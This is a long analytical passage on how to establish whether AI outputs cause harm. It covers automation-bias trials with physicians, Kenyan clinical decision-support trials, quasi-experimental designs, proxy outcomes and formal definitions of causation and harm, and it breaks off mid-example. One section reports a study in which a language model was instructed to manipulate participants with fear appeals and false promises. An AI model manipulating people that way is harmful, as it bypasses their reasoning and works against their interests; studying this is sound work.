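The clearest evidence that wrong outputs cause wrong decisions comes from trials that deliberately introduce errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained these errors.

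Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

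Each error probably had a larger effect than these averages show. Only three of the six cases had a planted error, so if the groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on each affected case was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and it could hardly have misled the others.

The trial has no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether a flawed assistant is worse than none. It also has no untrained group. The training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not fully protect the physicians from the assistant's errors.

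*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment that found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

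Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For both groups, the recommendations in three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also got a warning cue, which stated ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and showed an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models.

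The group with the cue scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, especially since the cue requires no extra work from a human reviewer. But the overall score doesn't show whether the doctors got better at resisting wrong advice, at adopting correct advice or at both, which a hospital would want to know. The cue also depends on the other models detecting the error. If they miss it, as ChatGPT did, the light will be green, and the doctor may be less careful than she would have been without it.

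### Why a small percentage can hide a large effect

Two other studies from 2026 report rates of harmful reversal that look low. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on screen. The main measure was whether each expert's estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for a type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert moved from the correct side to the wrong one in line with an incorrect AI estimate. In another 29, the AI led to a correction.

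In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered, read an analysis by one of eight language models and could then revise their answers. On average, 2.81% of trials ended in a harmful flip, from a right answer to a wrong one. The rate ranged from zero for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 6.6% for a small open model.

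Chanda and colleagues' study had 23 reversals in 736 decisions (3.1%), so the rate was in the low single digits in all three studies. The rates are low partly because a harmful reversal typically requires the person to be initially right and the output wrong, and most decisions don't meet that condition. Among decisions that did, the rate was 35% in the dermatology study and 10.3% in Cheng and colleagues' study. Anyone estimating risk before deployment needs to know both the rate among such decisions and how often they occur.

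The pathology study also had no group of experts who repeated the task without the AI. Estimates of tumour cells are known to vary a lot, so some of the 38 reversals may be experts giving a slightly different estimate two weeks later.

The pathology results show how the choice of measure can change the verdict. The experts' estimates got closer to the truth with AI: without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But when they moved an estimate across the 25% line to agree with the AI, they were wrong more often than right, by 38 to 29. The second result matters more for tracing harm, because a patient's treatment may depend on which side of the line the sample falls.

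Cheng and colleagues argue that the way a model presents information can mislead people even when the facts are right. Participants abandoned 10.3% of their correct answers when the model's answer was wrong, but also 5.6% when it was right. These latter switches resemble the six odd reversals in dermatology. One participant correctly answered a question about a patient with earwax and no hearing complaints, then switched because the model's analysis raised the possibility of unnoticed hearing loss.

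The argument is plausible, but the human experiment does not isolate the effect of wording, because different models gave different information as well as different phrasing. The part of the study that holds the information constant uses language models to simulate the decision-makers. A stronger test would show real clinicians the same facts worded in two ways.

### When good outputs do not become good decisions

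The concern so far has been that people follow wrong outputs, but failing to benefit from correct ones can be just as harmful. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

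When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

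In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, well below 94.9%. One reason is that users left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. Many participants who received a correct suggestion did not include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so users had to choose among them without the knowledge to do so.

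For chatbots, then, as in the bromide case, the chain needs another step at the start, from what the person typed to what the model replied. A high score on a medical exam is weak evidence about this step because an exam question already contains the relevant facts. Small differences in a question can also change the reply a great deal. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

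A person who stays at home after a chatbot misses her brain bleed can make a good case that a correct answer would have helped, at least if she would have followed it. Bean and colleagues' results make it harder to argue that she would have done better with a search engine, since the chatbot users and the control group chose the right action about equally often.

### Why people follow outputs

Automation bias, the usual explanation, can lead people to accept a wrong output or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In Cheng and colleagues' study, 58.9% of the written explanations the researchers coded showed signs of deference to the AI as an expert source.

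Deferring to a system is sometimes reasonable. CORA was more accurate than the average physician in the study, so a physician who knew this would have had good reason to take its disagreement seriously. But a reliable record doesn't show which outputs are wrong, and it makes checking feel like wasted effort because most checks find no error.

Anchoring is subtler. A person who anchors on an output doesn't accept it outright, but her own estimate moves towards it. A common measure is the weight of advice:

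weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI estimates 40%, and she settles on 30%. The weight she gave the AI's estimate is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5. If the true figure is 22%, the compromise has moved her from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong one, though she may feel she treated the AI sceptically because she rejected its number. In Rosbach and colleagues' model of the final estimates, the AI's estimates counted for nearly as much as the experts' own first estimates, with weights of 0.44 and 0.55.

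Time pressure seems to strengthen this pull. Half of the pathology images came with a ten-second countdown, and the AI's weight was 0.48 for those images, compared with 0.41 for the rest. Harmful reversals were equally frequent in both conditions (19 of 280 assessments in each), but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few reversals, this difference is only suggestive. Earlier research on time pressure has had mixed results, and a countdown is not much like the pressure of a long list of waiting samples.

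Less experienced experts relied more on the AI. So did experts who felt more confident while using it, which suggests that a doctor's confidence is weak evidence that she reached a conclusion independently.

#### Institutional pressure

A person may also follow an output that she does not believe. The NarxCare score for opioid risk is a likely example. Bamboo Health, which makes the score, states in its *NarxCare Fact Sheet* (2023) that nobody should use the overdose score as the "sole justification" for giving or refusing medication. The company's *NarxCare ORS Overview* (2023) adds that physicians and other licensed clinicians make all prescribing decisions.

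These statements establish who formally decides, but not what the doctor would have decided without the score. Drug Policy Facts' *Clinical Decision Support Tools and Pain Management* quotes a critique pointing out that doctors see the scores prominently on screen, although the technology entered clinical care without rigorous external validation. A doctor who prescribes opioids despite a high score may have to defend that choice if the patient overdoses. If she refuses to prescribe them, most of the harm falls on the patient. She therefore has a reason to follow the score even if she is sure it is wrong about this patient.

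Tests of persuasion can miss cases where an output changes what someone does without changing what they think. If researchers asked the doctor for her assessment before and after she saw the score, she might give the same answer twice and still refuse the prescription, so they would also need to record what she did. Training her to spot errors would not help much, because she has already spotted the error in this case.

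Researchers would also need to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the surveillance around it, the rival explanation for the refusals. NarxCare adds its scores to a basic report of the patient's prescription history. Researchers could randomly give some doctors the history alone and others the history with the score, while keeping the legal duties and monitoring the same. If refusals were equally common in both groups, the surveillance or the history itself would explain them better than the score.

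### What vignettes cannot show about practice

Most of this evidence comes from vignettes, which are written cases with a known answer. Vignettes let researchers count errors exactly, but they differ from practice in ways that could increase or decrease reliance.

The most important difference may be the order of events. In a before-and-after study, the participant has to form an opinion before she sees the output. In a busy clinic, the output may already be on the screen when a clinician opens the file, and she may never form an independent view. People are probably more willing to defend an answer they have already committed to, so the 64.6% resistance rate could be too high for settings where the output comes first. The rate can't be applied to those settings without a new test.

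Error rates differ too. In the trials in Pakistan, half of the recommendations in the affected groups were wrong, far more than anyone would tolerate in a working product. Doctors who notice several errors in an hour may become suspicious, while those who have used a good system for a year may have stopped checking. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time, and that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices.

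After answering, a real doctor can order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again next week, and any of these might catch the mistake. The dermatology participants were told not to consult anyone or anything else. But a real doctor also gets tired, gets interrupted and has other patients waiting. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that their participants may have been less diligent than at work, where a patient depends on the result.

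Trials in real settings avoid many of these problems, but their results can be harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. To check whether doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had its help from notes by doctors who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

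The trial's report calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a classifier for systematic differences could easily miss a few patients whose doctors changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Harmful reversals would probably be about that rare if they occurred at the rates in the vignette studies, roughly 3% to 7% of all decisions.

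Finding them would require knowing the doctor's view before she saw the chatbot's summary, or knowing the correct diagnosis for each patient. Similar experiments are possible outside medicine, for example with recruiters who receive biased recommendations. But even a perfect measurement of the first link shows only whether the output changed the decision. To learn whether the changed decisions hurt anyone, researchers have to follow the patients, as a trial in Kenyan clinics did.

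## Testing whether the action produced the harm

A doctor who follows a wrong output may do her patient no harm, because a pharmacist may query the prescription or the illness may clear up by itself. Other patients get worse whatever she does. Testing the second link therefore means finding out what happened to people after the decision and what would have happened after a different one.

A study in Nigeria suggests that most errors in care plans do not risk serious harm. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined patients whom community health workers had just seen, then judged the health workers' care plans. They found an error in 64% of the plans written without AI. They thought 52% of plans could cause short-term harm, such as extra symptoms, and 8.6% risked long-term harm, such as disability or death. Nobody carried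 out these plans, so the figures are expert estimates. Still, treating every error as a serious harm would have overstated the problem about sevenfold.

Some harms would have happened anyway. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients get worse after a wrong decision, and 40 of the same 1,000 would have got worse after the right one. The decision caused a net increase of ten cases. Comparing groups can show this increase, but it can't identify which of the 50 patients got worse because of the decision. This is the problem of the probability of causation in a single case.

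### Better records in Kenyan clinics

Two studies of the tool AI Consult examined both clinicians' decisions and what happened to their patients. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its electronic records. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads what the clinician types and returns a green light for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician can choose to open, or red for a serious concern the clinician must acknowledge. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree.

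*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians access to the tool. Physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each visit came from. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 24.2) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8 to 18.3). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

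The tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about seven per 100. If that is a 12.7% reduction, well over half of the visits without the tool contained a treatment error. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those treated without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those treated with it. Chance could easily explain that difference, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Most of what the raters counted as treatment errors evidently did not stop patients from feeling better within about a week.

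The raters also saw only the written record, and the tool led clinicians to write longer notes. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note can make the same treatment look better justified. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only fair (a kappa of 0.22). The raters didn't know which group a visit came from, so their disagreement is unlikely to have created the difference between the groups, but it makes any single rating weak evidence that a particular patient got the wrong treatment.

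Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool's advice did not actively cause harm in any of them. But in three cases the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one in which a pregnant patient received a drug that is unsafe in the first trimester. A correct alert might have led to a better outcome in these cases, even if the outcome would have been the same without the tool.

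### The trial that followed the patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then made patients' outcomes the main measure. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomised the 103 clinical officers rather than the patients, 52 with the tool and 51 without, because a clinician who learns something from the tool with one patient can't unlearn it for the next. This is a cluster-randomised trial, in which each clinician's patients form a cluster.

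The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which group each patient was in decided which events counted. The definition mixes harms with errors, since an inappropriate prescription counts as a failure whether or not it harmed the patient.

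Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect. The raw and adjusted comparisons point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while another had 90 and 585. If patients at one clinic do worse for unrelated reasons, the raw percentages combine that difference with the effect of the tool.

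Decisions did look better in the notes. In 2,000 visits that an expert panel reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and those of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high. At least two explanations could reconcile this with the lack of a clear effect on patients. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better without much treatment. If that is the explanation, the decisions improved but the second link is weak. The other possibility is that the notes improved more than the care did. This has some support, because the trial found no detectable difference in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of newly diagnosed high blood pressure, although these comparisons involved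 few patients.

The difference between the groups was probably diluted too. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the group without the tool had probably used it before. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red alerts, and any such habits in the group without it would have narrowed the difference.

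#### What the null result excludes

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They estimate the actual effect at five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, and conclude that a large effect is unlikely but a smaller one is possible. That conclusion seems fair for harm, since the range makes a large overall rise in treatment failure unlikely. It is less clearly justified for benefit, because the range still includes the fall the trial was designed to detect, which is ten fewer failures per 1,000.

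The data don't show whether the tool changed the risk of rare, serious harms. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, which is compatible with a large reduction in the odds or with almost twice the odds. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, another co-author, gave a figure of about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. Small effects require large trials because the required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than four times as many patients as detecting a fall from 2% to 1%.

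Like any trial that randomises access to a system, this one could have missed harms that were cancelled out by benefits to other patients, and it did not compare wrong outputs with correct ones. It would also have missed harms that appear after 14 days, such as the effects of untreated high blood pressure. The discussion's warning against reading the absence of a difference as evidence of equal safety is a better guide than the abstract's description of the assistance as "safe".

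### When nobody can run a trial

Often a hospital has already switched a system on for everyone, or the harm is too rare for an affordable trial to detect. Researchers then look for a comparison that the system's rules or rollout happened to create.

#### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

Many systems issue an alert only when a score crosses a threshold. People just above and just below the threshold should be comparable, so a jump in outcomes at that point estimates the effect of the alert. This method is called regression discontinuity, and that comparability is its key assumption (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026, *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*).

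In one example, researchers used data from 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for suspected lung clots to study whether the contrast dye used in CT scans damages the kidneys. Guidance recommended a scan with dye for patients whose test result was above a cutoff. Those patients were about 60 years old on average, compared with about 50 for patients below the cutoff, so simply comparing the two groups' kidneys would have been misleading. The age gap was much smaller close to the cutoff, where the researchers found no evidence of lasting damage, although their uncertainty interval included some damage.

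Doctors did not always follow the cutoff, so the researchers used a "fuzzy" version of the method. It suits decision-support systems well because it can estimate the second link:

effect of the action = jump in the outcome at the threshold ÷ jump in the share of people who receive the action

Suppose an alert increases the share of patients who get a drug by 20 percentage points and reduces the death rate by one percentage point. The drug then reduced the death rate by 1 ÷ 0.20, or five percentage points, among patients who got it because of the alert. This also assumes that the alert affects deaths only through the drug. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same assumption in research on algorithmic recommendations. If nurses also check flagged patients more often, the calculation wrongly counts any deaths those checks prevent as an effect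 of the drug.

The result applies only to people near the threshold, and the comparison fails if staff can move a score across the threshold or if another policy starts at the same point. People may also change their behaviour because a threshold exists. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) treats this effect as separate from the effect of receiving the treatment at the threshold. The same limits apply outside hospitals, for instance when researchers apply the method to predictions of school dropout.

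Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied an alert for hospital patients who were getting worse. Patients were scored repeatedly, and the study used each patient's highest score. Among 9,938 patients, the alert was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of a combined outcome: a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiopulmonary arrest. Staff make the call, so this outcome partly measures the human action rather than the harm.

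The alert may change a patient's highest score. Suppose a patient's first score is just over the threshold, and the care that follows stops her later scores from climbing. Her highest score stays just above the threshold, although it would have been far higher without the alert. Patients like her, who were heading for serious trouble, then appear in the group just above the threshold but not in the group just below it. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) gives an example in which alerts lower some patients' later scores and raise others'. In that example, a true reduction in risk of four percentage points appears as a one-point increase, and the usual check for a jump in the distribution of scores does not detect the bias. Using the first score instead avoids the problem if early and late treatment work equally well. The paper does not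 assess whether this bias affected any published study.

#### Introducing the system in stages

A hospital can use a stepped-wedge design, switching a system on ward by ward, preferably in random order, and comparing wards that have it with wards that don't have it yet. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* is a protocol for such a study in six general medicine units of a US hospital.

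The key assumption is that outcomes in the early and late wards would have followed the same trend without the system. A flu season that affects every ward equally would not bias the comparison, but extra nurses in the early wards would. The wards must also not influence each other. In the protocol's hospital, physicians work across many units, so they could carry habits they learned from the alerts into units that did not yet have the alerts.

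#### Matching similar people

Researchers can also pair each person who received a decision with a similar person who did not. This needs only existing records, but it assumes that those records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. In the chest scan example, the doctor might withhold blood thinners mainly from patients who look well to her. Those patients would tend to recover anyway, so the comparison would make withholding the drug seem harmless. Cattaneo and Titiunik point out more generally that adjusting for measured traits may leave unmeasured differences in place. A matched comparison is therefore usually weaker evidence than a sound threshold comparison, though it can cover people far from any threshold.

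#### Splitting an effect by path

An output can affect a person by several routes. An alert may lead a doctor to prescribe a drug, and it may also make nurses more watchful. Mediation analysis divides the total effect between the action of interest and everything else:

total effect = [Y(1, M₁) − Y(1, M₀)] + [Y(1, M₀) − Y(0, M₀)]

Here Y is the average outcome, and the first entry in each bracket is 1 if the alert appears and 0 if not. M₁ and M₀ are the treatments each patient would get with and without the alert. The first difference is the effect through treatment, and the second is the effect through all other routes.

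Suppose the alert reduces deaths from 10% to 8%, and deaths would have been 9.5% if the alert had appeared but treatment had stayed the same. Then 1.5 of the two percentage points come from the change in treatment and 0.5 from something else. Nobody can observe the 9.5%, because it describes patients who had the alert but received the treatment they would have had without it. Analysts have to estimate it, and their key assumption is that no unmeasured factor influences both treatment and outcome. Randomising the alert does not guarantee this, because doctors still choose the treatment.

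Agweyu and colleagues write that in the earlier AI Consult study, better documentation "mediated" the reduction in errors. That is possible, but nobody randomised the documentation, and clinicians who write fuller notes may make fewer errors because they are more careful.

### Why experiments usually stop at a proxy

Most experiments measure a proxy, an outcome that stands in for the harm. One reason is that the harm may be rare, as the Kenyan trial showed. Another is that risking the harm can be unethical, which is why nobody carried out the health workers' plans in Nigeria.

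Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, faced the same limit in experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push them towards one option. A comparison group read information cards instead. The study did not measure real harm, on the grounds that deliberately causing it in an experiment would be indefensible. Participants made decisions with small stakes, such as whether to give part of their bonus to a campaign group that, unknown to them, did not exist.

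The study distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation is a process harm whether or not it succeeds, because it bypasses a person's ability to reason. It also causes outcome harm if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests. The researchers counted responses with manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false promises, as a proxy for process harm. For outcome harm, they measured changes in belief and behaviour.

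The frequency of cues was a poor proxy for influence on people. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses contained a cue when the model was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was only told to persuade. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less persuasion, although the cues were not randomised.

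Cues are measured in the output, and changes in behaviour are measured at the first link, from output to action. Neither proxy establishes the second link, from action to harm, because someone may donate after hearing a good argument and be glad she did. Process harm can occur without the second link. If a person resists the manipulation and loses nothing, a but-for test on her later losses will find no harm, even if the attempt wronged her.

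A proxy can also depend on who measures it. Abaluck and colleagues asked academic physicians to judge 59 of the Nigerian cases from written records. By their count, AI feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients put the reduction at 3.6 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, especially from high blood pressure, while the examining physicians may have known which treatments their patients would keep up. Laboratory tests, which did not depend on either group's opinion, showed no significant improvement in detecting malaria, urinary tract infections or anaemia, but they could not settle the disagreement about blood pressure.

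### A checklist for choosing a proxy outcome

It is best to choose the proxy before seeing any results, and to ask:

- Which harm does it stand for, and how far along the chain is it? A rating of a prescription measures the action, while a hospital admission is much closer to the harm.
- Is there evidence that changing the proxy changes the harm? A correlation between them is not enough.
- Could the system move the proxy without helping or hurting anyone? Longer notes and extra calls to a rapid response team are both warning signs.
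- Could it point the wrong way? In the 2025 Kenyan study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been satisfied because they got the drugs they wanted.
- Does it reflect severity? The Nigerian physicians used a scale of healthy time lost, which separates a brief discomfort from a disability.
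- What could the assessors see? They should not know who had the AI system, and ideally they should have examined the person or have an independent test result.
- Is it common enough to measure in the available sample, and does the follow-up last long enough for the harm to appear?
- Whose outcomes are missing? People who were badly harmed may be the hardest to reach by phone.

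## Deciding causation when several causes were present

The but-for test fails when something else would have caused the same harm. For example, a doctor may rely on an AI tool's wrong reading when she would have missed the faint clot on her own. Two tools may give her the same wrong advice when either would have misled her. Or one error may make her stop looking before she reaches a second error in the file that would have led to the same harm. In each case the harm would have happened without the output she acted on, so the test does not count that output as a cause. A missing alert raises a different problem, because many other things that might have saved the patient also didn't happen.

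### Writing the case as equations

Computer scientists and philosophers describe such cases with structural causal models. A model consists of variables and of equations that state how each variable depends on the others. The original chest scan case needs three variables:

- R = 1 if the software returns "no abnormality"
- W = 1 if the doctor withholds the drug
- D = 1 if the patient declines

The equations are W = R, because the doctor follows the reading, and D = W, because the patient needs the drug. Facts outside the model, such as how the software works, make R equal 1. To find out what would have happened with a correct reading, the analyst overrides those facts by setting R to 0 and recalculates. W becomes 0, which makes D 0, so the wrong reading is a but-for cause of the decline.

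The equation W = R represents the first link and D = W the second, and each is only as reliable as the evidence for its link. The model supplies no evidence itself, but it lets us change one thing at a time while keeping track of the rest.

### Holding some facts fixed

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates the problem with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate, so the bottle would have broken even if Suzy hadn't thrown, yet her throw seems to be the cause. Halpern solves this by changing the supposed cause while holding some other facts as they actually were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if that stays true and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle doesn't break.

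Under this definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other facts such that, if they stay as they actually were, changing the event changes the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions. (This stops a sneeze from counting as part of the cause of a fire when someone sneezed while dropping a lit cigarette.)

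The set in the second condition can be empty, in which case the condition becomes the ordinary but-for test. Every but-for cause is therefore also an actual cause.

The faint clot case has the same structure as the bottle case. Let M = 1 if the doctor misses the clot in an unaided reading, which she attempts only if there is no software. She withholds the drug if R = 1 or M = 1. In fact R was 1 and M was 0, since she never read the scan unaided. Without the software, M becomes 1 and she still withholds the drug, so the software's reading fails the but-for test. But if we hold M at its actual value of 0 and remove the software's reading, she gives the drug, so the reading was an actual cause of her decision.

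This imagined situation leaves out both the software and the mistake the doctor would have made without it. It shows how the harm came about, not what would have happened without the software, so it is useful for explaining one patient's decline but not for deciding whether the hospital should have bought the software.

The result is different when two errors occur at once. Suppose a hospital's protocol is to withhold the drug if either the scan software or a separate risk score rules out a clot, and both wrongly do so. If only the scan result is corrected, the patient still doesn't get the drug, whatever else the analyst holds fixed, but correcting both results gets the patient the drug. The two outputs are therefore a cause together, and Halpern calls each one "part" of a cause. He notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

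The distinction makes the order of events important evidence. In the case of the patient with a recent brain haemorrhage, the doctor would have withheld the drug whatever the software returned. If she ruled out the drug as soon as she read his history, the software's reading played no part. If she considered both together, and either would have been enough for her, each was part of the cause. The patient's chart could look the same in both cases, so only a timestamped log or a note made at the time might distinguish them.

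Analysts can still disagree about which variables belong in the model, and different choices can lead to different verdicts. Halpern writes that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful, and he doesn't claim to have proved his own correct.

### Alerts that never came

In a structural model, a missing alert is a variable with the value 0, and that value can be a cause like any other. If a nurse would have responded to an alert and saved the patient, the alert's absence is a but-for cause of the death. Unfortunately, the same reasoning applies to a colleague who happened not to walk past the bed.

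Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give an example in which the equations alone are not enough to decide causation. An officer can order two soldiers to shoot someone or can stay silent. One soldier obeys orders, while the other is an enemy spy who does the opposite, so the victim dies either way. Calling the officer a cause of the death sounds right if the officer gives the order, but much less plausible if the officer stays silent, although the structure is the same.

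A common remedy is to add information about what normally happens or ought to happen. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) does this by combining the causal definition with a theory of defaults. The nurse could expect an alert that the system was installed to give, but not a visit from a passing colleague. This gives some formal support to counting the system's silence as a cause only when its task included giving the alert. But it also means that judgements about causation by omission depend partly on judgements about what should have happened.

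### Harm and the default level of welfare

A cause of a bad outcome is not always a harm, since the alternatives may have been no better. On the simplest definition, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. It uses the but-for test, so it has the same problem with backup causes.

Beckers and colleagues replace the but-for test with actual causation and add a default, a level of welfare that serves as the standard for the person in that situation. They give each outcome a number for how good it is for the person. An event then harms her if:

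- her actual outcome is below the default, and
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The default is meant to separate harming someone from failing to benefit them. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than if he had received the clubs, so the comparative account implies that Batman harmed him. The new definition avoids this conclusion if the default is that Robin has no clubs. But if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received clubs every season, the default is plausibly that he gets clubs, in which case Batman did harm him.

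The default is a level of welfare, whereas a baseline is an alternative course of events, but people can dispute either one. Beckers and colleagues imagine a system that is better than doctors overall at finding brain tumours but misses one that a human would probably have caught, and the patient dies. The family compares his death with the likely outcome of a human diagnosis, and the hospital compares it with the results its policy could have produced. Under the definition, this is a disagreement about the default, which the definition doesn't resolve.

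#### Two tools, one patient

The scan software and the risk score show where the two accounts differ. Suppose recovery on the drug has a value of 0.9, which is also the default, and the patient's actual decline has a value of 0.4. In one version, the doctor sees both wrong results together. In the other, she sees the scan result first and, as the protocol allows, never opens the score.

| What the doctor saw | Worse off than otherwise | Beckers and colleagues' definition |
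|---|---|---|
| both wrong results at once | neither output alone harmed him, but the pair did | neither output alone harmed him, but the pair did |
| the scan result only | neither output alone harmed him, but the pair did | the scan result harmed him, and the unopened score did not |

The accounts agree when both results appear together, so the more elaborate definition adds little there. In the second version, the scan result did no harm on the comparative account, because the score would have led to the same decision. That account can include the harm only by treating the two outputs as a pair, even though nobody read the score. Actual causation gives the more sensible answer, that the scan result caused the harm. The score never influenced the doctor, and if that fact is held fixed, a correct scan result would have got the patient his drug.

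The choice between the accounts also changes the number of people a treatment is counted as harming. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example from Richens, Beard and Thompson about a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

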